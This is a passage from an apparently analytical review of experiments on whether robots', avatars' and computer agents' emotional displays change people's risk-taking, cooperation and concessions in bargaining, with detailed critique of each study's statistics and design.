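The shape of the payoff curve could explain the higher earnings without any special reaction to bursts. Suppose students who play alone plan 32 pumps per balloon. To make 23% more pumps in total, counting burst balloons, the urged students would have to plan about 41. By the formula, they would burst 1.28 times as many balloons and earn 1.16 times as much, fairly close to the real figures. Pepper's prompts to students who had stopped early were also good advice, since they came before 50 pumps and the best plan is 64.

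### How certain is the increase?

Hanoch and colleagues' test on the number of pumps gave an extremely small p-value, which greatly overstates the certainty of the result. They used Poisson regression, a method for counts that treats each event as independent. Pumps aren't independent, because a bold person makes more of them on all 30 balloons.

Pump counts can vary far more than a Poisson model implies. *Virtual agents and risk-taking behavior in adolescence* (Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 113 adolescents did the balloon task. In one group, participants playing alone averaged 1,204 pumps. A Poisson model implies a standard deviation of about 35, the square root of the average. The actual standard deviation was 374, nearly eleven times as large. If the students in the Pepper study varied as much, the margin of error would also be about eleven times as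 wide, and the p-value for pumps would be about 0.03.

That is close to the result for earnings, which the researchers analyzed with a test that estimates the variation between people from the data. Students urged by the robot earned more than those who played alone (p = 0.02) and more than those with the silent robot (p = 0.03). The test on bursts is less distorted than the one on pumps, because the number of bursts varies between people only somewhat more than it would under a Poisson model. The experiment is moderate evidence that the robot's urging increased risk-taking.

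The study provides very little evidence about mood. "Why did you stop pumping?" is a prompt to act, and it could have the same effect in a cheerful voice, a bored voice or plain text. The researchers did not vary the robot's tone separately from its message or measure how the students felt. Students rated their overall impression of the robot almost the same whether it was silent (3.34 out of 5) or urged them on (3.40).

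### Urging against warning

In *Robots to the Rescue*, Gummerum, Hanoch and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with a robot that discouraged risk. Of 172 students, 51 played alone, 60 beside an encouraging Pepper and 61 beside a discouraging one, which made remarks such as "I think you are risking too much". This time the researchers used robust standard errors, which allow for large differences between people. They converted the students' earnings into raffle tickets for £10 vouchers instead of paying them out directly.

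The discouraging robot had a large effect. Students it warned made about 37% fewer pumps, burst about 33% fewer balloons and earned about 36% less than students who played alone. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction in pumps, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data, is 27% to 47%.

The encouraging robot had no detectable effect. Students beside it made about 4% fewer pumps than those who played alone, with an interval from 14% fewer to 8% more. An increase as large as the one in the first experiment falls well outside that range, so a small sample can't explain the failure to replicate. Some details had changed, including the payment and the timing of some prompts, but the results don't show which changes mattered, if any.

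Gummerum and colleagues suggest that random assignment may have produced unequal groups. Students who had played alone rated their willingness to take risks at 4.07 on a scale from 0 to 7, compared with 3.52 in both robot groups. But all the students answered after the game, so the robots may have changed their answers. In the first experiment, which also asked the question after the game, the students who had played alone also gave the highest ratings. If meeting a robot makes people describe themselves as more cautious, adjusting for these ratings would remove part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

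The adolescents in Di Dio and colleagues' experiment showed a similar pattern. They played alone and with an on-screen character that looked like either a robot or a human. Half heard encouragement to take risks, and the other half heard warnings.

| | Pumps alone | Pumps with the character | Gains alone | Gains with the character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraged (57 people) | 1,204 | 1,202 | 459 | 441 |
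| Warned (56 people) | 1,158 | 1,042 | 404 | 303 |

Warnings reduced both pumps and gains, encouragement changed neither significantly, and it made no difference whether the character looked human. The evidence that machines can discourage risk-taking is therefore stronger than the evidence that they can encourage it. The warnings were bad advice in the balloon task, because most of the warned players were already stopping too early. The researchers in both studies suggest using such machines to prevent harmful behaviour, which still makes sense for gambling or dangerous driving.

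In these experiments, the "discouraging" machine told people that they were taking too much risk, whereas in Guards and Treasures, Pepper belittled players without telling them which gate to choose. A gloomy robot might make people cautious even without warning them, but neither experiment tested that.

### Adding touch

Ren and Belpaeme used a NAO robot to test whether touch makes urging more effective. Each of 38 people did the balloon task four times, in varying order: alone, with a robot that only urged them on verbally, with a robot that also invited them to shake hands, give a high five or touch its head, and with the robot on their lap. The robot said the same things in all three robot conditions.

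| Condition | Adjusted average pumps | Average profit | Stress index |
|---|---|---|---|
| No robot | 55 | €8.48 | 0.69 |
| Urging only | 56 | €9.53 | 0.66 |
| Urging and brief touch | 62 | €9.31 | 0.47 |
| Urging with the robot on the lap | 61 | €9.36 | 0.69 |

Words alone had almost no effect, so this study also failed to replicate the first Pepper result. Adding touch raised the score by five or six pumps. Profits did not differ significantly, which is unsurprising near the peak of the payoff curve. By the formula, moving from 55 to 62 pumps raises average earnings by only about half a penny per balloon.

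The stress index, calculated from heartbeats, was lowest with brief touch. People were no calmer with the robot on their lap than without a robot, and many said that it felt like holding a baby and became heavy. But they took just as much risk as with brief touch, so lower stress can't explain the extra risk in both touch conditions. The version with brief touch also took about 15 minutes, compared with 8 for urging alone and 6 for no robot, so people had more time to think or get bored.

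In *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024), the same researchers added an experiment in which 36 other people touched a plastic box with a surface like NAO's. Touching the box had no effect, and they concluded that touching the robot has an effect because it is social. That is plausible, but replacing the robot with a box also removed its voice, gestures and spoken urging, so people might respond to touch only when something is also talking to them.

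The experiment compared ways of interacting with a robot that seemed cheerful throughout, so mood was not the variable here either. After their first session with NAO, people rated it as fairly happy (3.6 out of 5) and not sad (1.5). The only feeling or wish they rated significantly differently between conditions was how much the robot wanted to be touched.

### Admiration and contempt from an avatar

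Tanaka and Haruno (2025), in *Feedback from an avatar facilitates risk-taking by modulating the amygdala response*, used choices between a sure sum and a gamble to study facial expressions. Their Japanese institute, NICT, gives an example in its statement *Facial Expressions of Avatars Promote Risky Decision-Making* (2025). People could take 80 yen for certain or a 33% chance of 300 yen, which is worth 99 yen on average. An observer's face showed admiration if they gambled and won, and contempt if they gambled and lost. They saw no reaction after a safe choice.

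The face switched between a real one and an animated avatar about every ten rounds. Participants had met the observer in person and believed that the avatar copied that person's expressions live over a camera, but the researchers had recorded all the clips in advance. So participants thought a human, not an AI agent, was judging them throughout, and that only the person's appearance changed.

People gambled more often when they saw the avatar, in a first experiment with 28 people (p = 0.012) and in a second with 51 people, each tested in a brain scanner (p = 0.008). The difference was clearest when the gamble was moderately better than the sure sum. The second experiment used only the kinds of gamble that had produced a difference in the first. This was a fair test of whether the effect would recur in new people, but it probably makes the effect look larger than it would be across all gambles.

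To explain the result, Tanaka and Haruno fitted a model in which a gamble's value depends on its reward and on uncertainty about which expression will follow. They measured this uncertainty as entropy, which is highest when the two expressions are equally likely. In their best-fitting model, people valued the uncertainty more when the face was an avatar. How much this value differed between the two faces closely matched how much each person's gambling differed between them (R² = 0.80, where 1 is a perfect match).

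That match is weaker evidence than it looks. The weight on uncertainty was the only part of the model that could differ between the avatar and the real face, so almost any difference in gambling would appear as a difference in that weight, whatever its cause. The expression also depended entirely on whether the person won, so uncertainty about the face was the same as uncertainty about the money. Activity in the amygdala, a region involved in processing emotion, varied with the same weight, but the brain scans don't show that the expressions caused the gambling.

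In a pilot, people gambled about as often when the real face reacted as when nobody was watching, and more often with the avatar than in either case. An observer's admiration and contempt may therefore have little effect on gambling when they appear on a real face. But the experiments never compared an admiring avatar with a contemptuous or neutral one over a whole session. They show that an avatar can change how people respond to a human judge, but not whether an AI agent's mood would have a similar effect.

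### Expressions without advice

Two other sets of experiments come closer to isolating the effect of the emotional display, because the display carried no advice and was unrelated to the gamble's result. In *Taking gambles at face value* (Winkielman and colleagues, 2022), students saw a photograph of a face before each choice and had to say whether it was male or female, which made them look at the face without drawing attention to its expression. The expressions appeared in random order.

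In the first experiment, 44 students repeatedly chose whether to keep a dollar of play money or invest it, with an even chance of gaining $1.50 or losing the dollar. Investing gained 25 cents on average, so the best policy was to invest every time. Students invested less often after an angry face than after a neutral or happy one, with no difference between neutral and happy faces.

The second experiment showed the emotional face for only a hundredth of a second before a neutral one, to make it harder for students to use the expression as a deliberate cue. Students invested 70.8% of the time after a happy face, 66.4% after a neutral one and 66.9% after an angry one. The overall difference was not quite significant (p = 0.052). Each expression appeared about 18 times, so each student made, on average, less than one extra investment after happy faces than after either of the others. Unlike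 in the first experiment, only the happy face differed from the neutral one.

A third experiment measured risk-taking separately from how well students played. In one of its two tasks, 23 students chose between gambles that would win or lose 20, 40 or 80 points with even odds. All three are worth zero on average, so choosing the largest is riskier but no less rational. Students chose the largest gamble most often after a happy face. The fourth experiment repeated this task and included sad and disgusted faces. It found no effect on how often students chose the riskiest gamble, but they chose the safest one less often after a happy face.

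Across the four experiments, participants took more risks with happy faces than with negative ones, which is some evidence for a general effect of valence. But the samples were small, and Winkielman and colleagues acknowledge that the card task had only about a 50% chance of detecting effects of the size they observed. They also didn't correct for multiple comparisons between individual expressions. Because there were so many possible comparisons, and different ones reached significance in each experiment, the general direction is more believable than any single result.

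In the emoji experiment, by contrast, people who saw the smile made slightly more safe choices, as mood maintenance predicts. Ng and colleagues paid each person for one randomly chosen decision, at £1 per 100 tokens, so the choices had real consequences. But the difference was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.06 fewer safe choices out of ten to 1.33 more. If the sure sums rise in steps of 10 tokens, the estimated difference means that people who saw the smile valued the gamble about 6 pence less. Excluding people who answered inconsistently made the result significant, but the emoji was already on the screen when they made their choices, so it may have affected who was excluded and made the remaining groups less comparable.

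The results may disagree because the photographs changed from one choice to the next, so each student could react to the contrast between a happy face and an angry one, whereas each person in the emoji experiment saw the same expression 30 times. That makes the emoji more like a mood and the photographs more like brief emotions. Other possible reasons are that the emoji experiment used real money and always offered a choice between a guaranteed payment and a gamble that could pay nothing. Both effects are also small and uncertain enough to be chance, so there may be no real disagreement.

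### Which studies isolate mood

| Study | What differed between conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hanoch and colleagues | A robot's urging, a silent robot or no robot | More risk with urging |
| Gummerum and colleagues | A robot's urging, a robot's warnings or no robot | Less risk with warnings, no change with urging |
| Di Dio and colleagues | An on-screen character's urging or warnings, or playing alone | Less risk with warnings, no change with urging |
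| Ren and Belpaeme | Touch added to a robot's urging | More risk with touch |
| Tanaka and Haruno | The same person's reactions on an avatar or a real face | More risk with the avatar |
| Winkielman and colleagues | Happy, neutral or negative photographs | More risk after happy faces |
| Ng and colleagues | A smiling or a neutral emoji | Slightly less risk with the smile |

None of the seven experiments shows that an AI system's expressed mood changes how much risk people take. Only the photograph and emoji experiments isolate whether the displayed emotion was positive or negative, and neither used a machine that people interacted with. The robot and on-screen character experiments did, but they varied what the machine told people to do, or whether people touched it. They show that a machine can talk people out of risks and perhaps into them.

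Mood could still affect how well urging or warning works. Among the students whom Pepper warned, those with a better impression of the robot made fewer pumps. But they gave their impressions after the game, so they may have liked the robot more because they had followed its advice. To test whether mood matters, researchers could have a robot give either a warning or a neutral remark, each worded the same way in a cheerful and a gloomy voice, with a separate group for each of the four combinations. If the number of pumps differed between the voices after the neutral remark, that would be an effect of mood alone. If it differed only after the warning, mood would be making the advice more or less persuasive.

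## Measuring cooperation and concessions

In the balloon task and the lotteries, a player's result depends on their own choice and on chance. In bargaining and the prisoner's dilemma, it also depends on what another player does next, which that player's expressions may help to predict. The inference route therefore has much more scope to affect decisions in these games than in Guards and Treasures, where players could read the odds on the screen.

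### What researchers count

The usual measure in a repeated prisoner's dilemma is the cooperation rate, the share of rounds in which the participant cooperates. Someone who cooperates in 13 of 20 rounds has a rate of 65%. The rate doesn't show the order of the choices. One person might cooperate for the first 13 rounds and defect in the last seven, while another switches between cooperating and defecting throughout. Researchers therefore also look at what people do right after the opponent cooperates or defects.

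A player may defect because they expect the opponent to defect, or because they expect it to cooperate and want to take advantage. Researchers can't tell which from the choice alone, but they can measure expected cooperation by asking the player before each round how likely the opponent is to cooperate.

In bargaining studies, researchers record every offer and calculate the concession, which is how far a person's demand falls between their first offer and their last. A seller who starts at $150 and ends at $135 has conceded $15. Researchers also record whether the two sides reach an agreement and the agreement's combined value to them. A large concession isn't necessarily a mistake, because a seller who refuses to move may end up with no deal.

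### Keeping the opponent's moves fixed

A machine that expresses anger may also make different offers, as the language models in *Deal Me Maybe* did. Researchers then can't tell whether people responded to the anger or to the offers, so experimenters fix the machine's moves and vary only the emotion it expresses.

Researchers can fix the AI system's whole sequence of moves or only the rule that produces them. The best-known rule for the prisoner's dilemma is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

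A fixed rule can still produce different moves, as with a seller that matches each concession. Suppose someone who would have defected in round 4 cooperates because the machine smiled. A machine playing tit-for-tat then cooperates in round 5, which gives that person another reason to cooperate in round 6. The final cooperation rate therefore includes both the smile's direct effect and the effects of the moves that followed. First-round choices are a useful check because the machine hasn't yet displayed anything, so the display can't explain any difference between the groups in that round.

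### Angry and happy computer negotiators

De Melo, Carnevale and Gratch (2011), in *The Effect of Expression of Anger and Happiness in Computer Agents*, used a fixed sequence of offers. They told 150 students that they would negotiate with a computer. Each student was selling mobile phones and had to agree on a price, a warranty period and the length of a service contract. Each issue had nine levels, and the best possible deal earned the student 760 points. More points meant a better chance of winning $100, and students who reached no deal got no points.

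The computer made everyone the same six offers, which rose from 110 points to 285. After the student's offers in rounds 1, 3 and 5, the computer expressed anger, happiness or no emotion. Some students read the emotion as text, such as "I am starting to get really angry", and others saw it on an animated face.

| Computer's display | Students analysed | Average concession |
|---|---|---|
| Angry | 41 | 151 points |
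| No emotion | 45 | 100 points |
| Happy | 40 | 48 points |

Students conceded about 102 points more to the computer that expressed anger than to the one that expressed happiness. A student who moved down one level on all three issues gave up 95 points, so the gap is roughly $5 on the price plus a month each on the warranty and the contract. The gap is about three-quarters of a standard deviation, which is large for this kind of research.

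Only the difference between the angry and happy computers was statistically significant. Concessions to the computer without emotion were almost exactly halfway between the two, which suggests that anger increased concessions and happiness reduced them. But neither emotion differed reliably from no emotion (p = 0.16 in both cases), so the experiment can't establish either effect separately.

The computer displayed the same emotion whatever the student offered, so the display was closer to a mood than to a reaction. De Melo and colleagues say the result occurred because students took anger to mean that the computer wouldn't accept much less, and happiness to mean that they could ask for more. The experiment didn't ask students what they thought the computer would accept, so this explanation comes from earlier research on negotiation between people.

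The wording of the text messages may also have influenced students, apart from the emotion it conveyed. One angry message called the student's offer "ridiculous", which judges the offer as well as expressing anger. The gap between angry and happy was 136 points with text and 73 with faces. With about 20 students in each group, the difference between these gaps could easily be due to chance (p = 0.55). Still, 73 points is the better estimate of the effect of emotion alone, because the faces contained no words.

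A more serious problem is that the researchers left out the 24 students who reached a deal before round 6. They followed earlier studies, which assumed that such people weren't taking the task seriously. But these students had accepted an offer worth at most 285 of the 760 points, so they may have conceded the most. The exclusions were also uneven across groups, which each started with 24 to 27 students. The analysis includes 24 who read happy text but only 16 who saw a happy face. Excluding people for what they did after seeing the display weakens the random assignment, and the direction of any bias is hard to guess.

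### The same smile after cooperation and after exploitation

In the prisoner's dilemma, an expression's meaning depends on what has just happened. In *The interplay of emotion expressions and strategy in promoting cooperation*, De Melo and Terada (2020) gave an on-screen opponent one of two patterns of facial reactions.

| Result of the round | Cooperative pattern | Competitive pattern |
|---|---|---|
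| Both cooperate | Joy | Regret |
| Opponent exploits the participant | Regret | Joy |
| Participant exploits the opponent | Anger | Anger |
| Both defect | Neutral | Neutral |

By reverse appraisal, a smile after mutual cooperation suggests that the opponent will keep cooperating, while the same smile after the opponent exploits the player suggests that it will do so again. The meaning of regret also depends on the outcome. An opponent that shows regret after mutual cooperation seems sorry to have missed a chance to exploit the player.

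In the experiment, 321 participants played 20 rounds online. Players earned 7 points for defecting against a cooperator, 5 each for mutual cooperation, 3 each for mutual defection and 2 for cooperating against a defector. Points became tickets in a $30 lottery. A program chose all the opponent's moves and expressions, but participants believed they were playing against another person. In the terms used here, the face was an agent that participants thought was an avatar. They reported their own feelings after each round and expected the other player to see these reports.

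The opponent also followed one of two strategies. Under the generous strategy, it cooperated in the first round and whenever the participant had cooperated in the previous round. If the participant had defected, it still cooperated 18% of the time when it had cooperated itself and 36% of the time when both had defected. Under the extortionate strategy, it defected in the first round. After that, it cooperated 69% of the time if both had cooperated in the previous round, 54% of the time if only the participant had, and never if the participant had defected.

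Both strategies reward steady cooperation, but they divide the gains differently. Against someone who always cooperates, the extortionist cooperates in about 64% of rounds and earns 5.7 points per round. The other person earns 0.64 × 5 + 0.36 × 2 = 3.9, which is still more than the 3 they would earn by always defecting. Against the generous opponent, always cooperating earns 5 points per round and always defecting earns about 4.2. Over a long game, an expression that encouraged people to cooperate would therefore usually have raised their earnings with either opponent.

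### A small share of variance, two rounds in twenty

Strategy explained 22.5% of the variance in cooperation and emotion explained 2.4% (p = 0.006). Shares of variance depend on squared differences, which makes small effects look even smaller. People cooperated about 31 percentage points more with the generous opponent than with the extortionist, or roughly six more rounds out of 20. They cooperated about 10 points more with the cooperative faces than with the competitive ones, or roughly two more rounds.

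These figures also show how important it is to keep the machine's moves the same across moods. If a "friendly" setting also shifted the machine's play only a third of the way from extortionate to generous, that shift could affect people as much as the faces did.

In De Melo and Terada's separate analyses of the two opponents, the faces had a clear effect with the generous opponent (p = 0.003) and no detectable effect with the extortionist (p = 0.45). The standard test of the interaction, meaning whether the effect of emotion depends on strategy, showed only a trend (p = 0.068). De Melo and Terada conclude that the faces mattered with the generous opponent and had no effect with the extortionist, but a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in another don't show that the two groups differ without a significant interaction.

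The researchers also tested whether people cooperated more when the generous opponent showed cooperative faces than in the other three conditions (p < 0.001). This can be true without any interaction between faces and strategy. Suppose people cooperate 40% of the time with a competitive-looking extortionist and 65% with a competitive-looking generous opponent, and that cooperative faces add 5 points in both cases. Cooperation with the generous opponent showing cooperative faces is then 70%, compared with an average of 50% in the other three conditions, even though the faces had the same effect with both strategies. The standard test is more appropriate here, and its result doesn't settle whether the effect of the faces depends on the opponent's strategy.

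If the faces really did matter less with the extortionist, a good explanation is that participants didn't believe them. They rated the cooperative expressions as less genuine when they came from the extortionist, which makes sense if an opponent looks sorry and then cheats again. De Melo and Terada also suggest that people look to emotions when an opponent's behaviour is uncertain, and that the extortionist's behaviour wasn't uncertain. This explanation fits less well, because the extortionist was more predictable than the generous opponent only to someone who kept defecting. To someone who kept cooperating, the generous opponent was perfectly predictable, while the extortionist was almost as unpredictable as a coin toss.

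The experiment is also weaker evidence about the two meanings of a smile than it seems. The generous opponent never exploited anyone who had cooperated in the previous round, so a participant who always cooperated saw either 20 smiles or 20 looks of regret. A preference for smiling opponents would have produced the same result. The 2014 experiments on reverse appraisal are better evidence because they compared smiles from competitive and cooperative counterparts.

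### Did expectations cause the cooperation?

Participants expected more cooperation from opponents with cooperative faces (p = 0.002). The evidence that those faces made them feel more joy was weaker (p = 0.087). De Melo and Terada used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the faces' effect on cooperation occurred through intermediate variables. Expectations accounted for 5.5 points of the 9.6-percentage-point difference in cooperation. The 2 points that remained after accounting for both expectations and participants' own emotions were not statistically significant.

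This supports the inference route over contagion. The opponent's strategy also worked partly through people's emotional response to being treated well or badly, with about 20 points of its effect passing through expectations and 12 through joy. But people seem to have used the opponent's face mainly to predict its next move.

The researchers could assign faces at random but not expectations, which weakens the evidence that the faces work by changing expectations. The generous opponent always cooperated after the participant did, so participants who often cooperated had good reason to expect cooperation in return. Cooperating could therefore have raised their expectations, which would explain some of the link between expectations and cooperation. A better test would be to tell some participants the opponent's exact rule. If the faces work by changing expectations, they should have little effect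 on those participants.

### A larger experiment with a neutral face

The 2020 experiment had no neutral face, so it couldn't show whether friendly expressions increased cooperation or unfriendly ones reduced it. De Melo, Terada and Santos (2021) added a neutral face in *Emotion expressions shape human social norms and reputations*. They used the same two strategies with 711 participants, who also learned at the start that their opponent had a good, bad or unknown reputation. As before, participants thought they were playing against people.

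Participants cooperated more with the cooperative faces than with either the neutral (p = 0.019) or the competitive ones (p = 0.011). The cooperative faces therefore seem to have increased cooperation, with no sign that the competitive faces reduced it relative to the neutral ones. The article reports no interaction between emotion and strategy for cooperation, even though this sample was more than twice as large. This is another reason to doubt that faces matter only with generous opponents.

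The faces also affected how people judged the opponent afterwards. An opponent that started with a bad reputation ended with a good one only if it both played generously and displayed cooperative emotions.

In October 2026, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, restated the human effect sizes so that they could compare people with AI models. The partial eta squared was 0.015 for emotion, 0.016 for reputation and 0.183 for strategy. Expressions thus mattered about as much as a stranger's reputation, and both mattered far less than how the opponent played. (The paper credits the human data to a 2023 study, but these are the figures from the 711-person experiment.)

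The paper also reports how people behaved in the last round against the generous opponent, when they had no future cooperation to protect and were certain to earn more by defecting. Across the three reputations, 64% still cooperated with the cooperative faces, compared with 43% with neutral faces and 48% with competitive ones. A gap of 21 percentage points between cooperative and neutral faces would be unusual by chance, although it is one of many possible comparisons. If the gap is real, cooperative faces make some people willing to give up points for an opponent, as well as helping people predict what it will do. An expectation of cooperation can't explain that willingness.

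The AI models played the same game and saw pictures of the same faces. Of the older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash responded to the faces much more strongly than people did (0.114), while GPT-4o (0.030) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.012) were closer to the human figure. Among three later models that reason before answering, only Gemini 3's cooperation varied significantly with the face. The faces still affected what all three models expected, so the models recognised the expressions but gave them little weight. These effect sizes aren't directly comparable with human ones, because repeated runs of one model vary less than different people do, which makes any effect look larger.

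### Angry and sad robots

The results described so far come from faces on screens, but Hsieh and Cross (2022), in *People's dispositional cooperative tendencies towards robots*, used Cozmo, a small toy robot on the table in front of the participant. In each round, the participant and the robot each chose whether to share coins or keep them. The researchers published their plan in advance, and the journal accepted it before they had results, which makes a null finding easier to trust.

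Sixty people at the University of Glasgow played 10 rounds with a robot that displayed no emotion, then 15 rounds with each of two robots that did. When a participant kept the coins after the robot had shared, one robot showed anger by frowning and hitting the table with its arm, and the other showed sadness by sighing and lowering its head. Both looked happy after mutual cooperation. Each robot made five fixed moves and then followed tit-for-tat.

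The researchers predicted that people who had cooperated a lot with the first robot would feel sympathy for the sad one and turn against the angry one, while people who had cooperated little would exploit the sad robot and give in to the angry one.

| Robot | Average cooperation rate |
|---|---|
| No emotion (always first) | 37% |
| Sad | 30% |
| Angry | 25% |

They found no sign of this pattern (p = 0.80). Participants who cooperated with the first robot also cooperated more with the other two, whatever emotion the robots expressed. Cooperation with the sad and angry robots differed by less than one round in 15. This difference was not significant in the main analysis (p = 0.058, against a planned threshold of 0.022) or in a second analysis that included the 14 results the first had to exclude (p = 0.45).

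The study's full title states that people's tendencies "are unaffected by robots' negative emotional displays", which is a stronger claim than the data support. The researchers had planned for up to 180 participants but stopped at 60 because the estimated interaction was tiny. But the estimate was also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.41 to 0.53. The upper end is about as large as the effect of people's own tendency to cooperate (0.54), the strongest influence in the study.

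Some participants also saw very little anger or sadness. The robot displayed these emotions only when it shared and the participant didn't. A participant who kept the coins every time saw the display three times, because the robot shared only in rounds 1, 2 and 5 and then copied their refusals. Afterwards, 67% of participants described the angry robot as angry and 52% described the sad one as sad.

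The experiment also doesn't show whether displaying emotion is better or worse than displaying none. Cooperation was lower with both emotional robots, but participants always played with the unemotional one first, and people tend to cooperate less as these games go on. The experiment does show that swapping anger for sadness made no large difference to how people treated a robot they could see and touch. Hsieh and Cross describe a smaller experiment, with only 14 participants, in which cooperation also did not increase when a NAO robot reacted emotionally.

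### When people ignored the negotiator's face

The other main null result comes from *The Influence of Emotion Expression on Perceptions of Trustworthiness in Negotiation* (Antos, De Melo and colleagues, 2011), in which 88 people each negotiated with 12 computer agents, for a total of 1,056 negotiations. It appeared in the same year as the experiment with the angry and happy phone buyers, and two researchers worked on both.

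The two sides had to divide twelve coins, three each of gold, silver, bronze and iron. A silver coin was worth 7 points to the person and 2 to the agent, and an iron coin was worth 2 to the person and 7 to the agent. If the person traded an iron coin for a silver one, each side gained 5 points. The researchers could therefore measure both how much people conceded and how well they found deals that benefited both sides.

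The agents used four strategies, from a selfish one that never offered more than a single coin to one that offered an even split. Some had no face, some had a blank face, and others always smiled, always looked angry, or smiled at good offers and looked angry at bad ones. The researchers predicted that anger would make people concede more and that smiles would help both sides find better deals.

Neither prediction held. The agent's strategy strongly affected how much people conceded, but its expression had almost no effect on concessions, how often people walked away, or the total value of the deals. Antos and colleagues suggest that the strategies were so predictable that people could see what the agent was doing without looking at its face. They conclude that people seem to ignore an expression when it adds no useful information.

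The researchers arrived at this explanation after seeing the results, and the experiment didn't test it. It also has to account for the phone negotiations, where the computer's expression was equally unrelated to people's offers but still had a large effect. One important difference is that the phone sellers negotiated only once and saw the emotion three times, so they had little chance to discover that it never changed, while people who met twelve agents for up to 15 rounds each had many chances.

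The agents that reacted to offers should have been more informative, but they smiled too easily. In round t, such an agent smiled at any offer worth at least 1.5 × t points to it, out of a possible 72. One gold coin was worth 10 points, so for the first few rounds a person could get a smile by giving up one coin in twelve. Because almost any offer would get a smile, people could learn little from it about what the agent would accept. A null average can also hide two effects that cancel out, as happened in the 800-person experiment on anger by Xiao and colleagues. Antos and colleagues didn't measure people's beliefs about the agent's limits.

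The faces did influence which agents people chose as partners. After every three negotiations, people picked one of the three agents they had just met for a trust game, in which the agent tripled whatever they gave it and then returned a share. The three agents had used the same strategy but different expressions. When the agents were selfish, people chose the angry one 25 percentage points more often than the smiling one. When the agents matched people's concessions, people preferred the smiling one by the same margin. People seem to have trusted agents whose expressions fitted their behaviour, although they didn't give those agents more points.

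People also negotiated for about two rounds longer with a selfish agent when it smiled, before accepting its terms or leaving, perhaps because the smile made it seem willing to compromise. For a business, the time customers spend and their repeat business can matter as much as the price of one sale, so an experiment that measures only concessions could miss effects that a seller would value.

### What makes a display informative

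The positive and null results are consistent if a display changes decisions only when people believe it reveals something the opponent's moves don't. The phone sellers didn't know the computer's limits and could easily have inferred them from its anger. The coin players could work out the agent's strategy from its offers. People discounted an extortionist's expressions of regret because they contradicted its moves.

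Researchers mostly proposed this account after the fact, to explain why one setting produced an effect and another didn't. It can also fit nearly any result unless the experimenter decides in advance how informative the display is. None of these experiments ran the direct test, which would compare an expression that predicts the opponent's next move with the same expression shown at random.

The account helps explain why the same emotion can have different effects in different games. In *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* (de Melo and Terada, 2019), people played 20 rounds against a tit-for-tat strategy, and joy after mutual cooperation led to more cooperation than joy after exploitation. But in *Emotion expression and cooperation under collective risks* (de Melo, Santos and Terada, 2023), where groups decided how much to invest in a shared good with uncertain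 future returns, anger led people to contribute more than joy did. People may have taken joy as a sign that everyone in the group had done enough, and anger as a sign that they hadn't. Either way, a mood can be called "cooperative" or "competitive" only in relation to a particular game.

### Live faces and rewritten messages

Two studies from 2026 examine emotional signals sent between people through technology. In *Real-time Facial Communication Restores Cooperation After Defection in Social Dilemmas* (Oudah and Wooders, 2026), 172 students in Abu Dhabi played at least 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma in fixed pairs. A webcam tracked each player's face. Depending on the condition, the partner saw either a simple cartoon avatar displaying the player's strongest expression or no face at all.

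Players who could see an avatar cooperated more. In the researchers' model, a typical player's chance of cooperating rises from about 67% to 76% with an avatar. The avatars made little difference after a round in which both players cooperated, but after either player defected, players who could see an avatar were more likely to return to cooperation. Oudah and Wooders suggest that a look of sadness or guilt makes a defection easier to forgive.

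The evidence is weaker than the reported p-value (below 0.001) implies. The model contains 86 player numbers for 172 players, which suggests that each number covers two people, one from each condition. If so, the analysis treated different people as the same person measured twice, which made the margin of error about a third of what it should be. With a corrected margin, the p-value would be roughly 0.03, and higher still after accounting for partners' influence on each other. The two conditions also ran about five months apart, so the students may have differed in other ways.

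The result about forgiveness may reflect higher cooperation overall. If pairs with avatars were more cooperative, their defections were more often isolated lapses, and a pair is likely to recover from a lapse with or without a face on the screen. Because the comparison group saw no face, the study also can't separate the effect of the expressions from the effect of having a face there.

In *AI-Based Writing Assistants for Emotional Tone*, Hagedorn, Klinger and Sassenberg (2026) studied software that advises people on the tone of a negotiation message. In the first two experiments, 1,532 people in the UK each wrote a message to an imagined negotiating partner. The assistant then recommended a more positive or a more negative tone, and in some conditions also highlighted the word that most needed changing. People tended to accept advice more readily when AI had tailored it to their message,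 and they accepted advice to sound more negative as readily as advice to sound more positive.

In a third experiment, 408 people read the original and revised messages as if they had received them. The revisions changed how readers judged the tone and the sender, and how willing they said they were to make concessions. Because the negotiation was imagined, their stated willingness is weaker evidence than the phone sellers' offers. The writers revised the messages themselves, so they could have changed their requests along with the tone.

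In both studies, recipients believed the emotion came from a person. In the experiments where people knew they were facing a machine, it was a scripted program or a toy robot. None of these experiments had people negotiate with a language model that displayed an emotion. Such a model could explain its anger, answer a challenge and refer to what the person had just said, which might make the display more believable than three prewritten sentences. The display could also be less informative if people assume that a company chose the tone. To find out, researchers would have to set the model's offers by fixed rules and ask people, before each of their own offers, what they think the model will accept.

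## Ruling out other explanations

A researcher can build two versions of a machine that differ only in mood, assign people to them at random, and still misread the result. Participants may have thought the machine was a person, guessed what the researcher hoped to find, or improved with practice. Some of these possibilities would mean that the mood didn't cause the difference, and others that it did, but only in conditions that a customer talking to a known chatbot would never encounter.

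### Who the participant thinks is there

In the two large prisoner's dilemma experiments with expressive faces, participants thought they were playing with another person but were playing with a program. The results apply to machines that people know are machines only if people respond to a machine's expressions as they would to a person's. According to the "computers are social actors" theory, they do, because people apply social habits to anything that gives social cues. But Blascovich and colleagues argue that a face has more influence when people believe there is a mind behind it.

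*The Effect of Agency on the Impact of Emotion Expressions* (de Melo, Gratch and Carnevale, 2013) tested this by changing only what people believed about their opponent. Some participants read that they faced a "computer agent", and others that they faced another participant's avatar. Everyone actually faced a program, which used the same strategy and facial expressions for both groups. In the first experiment, 126 students played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a tit-for-tat strategy that began by defecting. In the second, 78 people negotiated the sale of phones, as in the 2011 experiment, with a program that showed either an angry or a neutral face.

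| | Believed it was a computer | Believed it was a person |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation rate with cooperative faces | 64% | 73% |
| Cooperation rate with competitive faces | 54% | 55% |
| Average concession to an angry face | 167 points | 287 points |
| Average concession to a neutral face | 157 points | 102 points |

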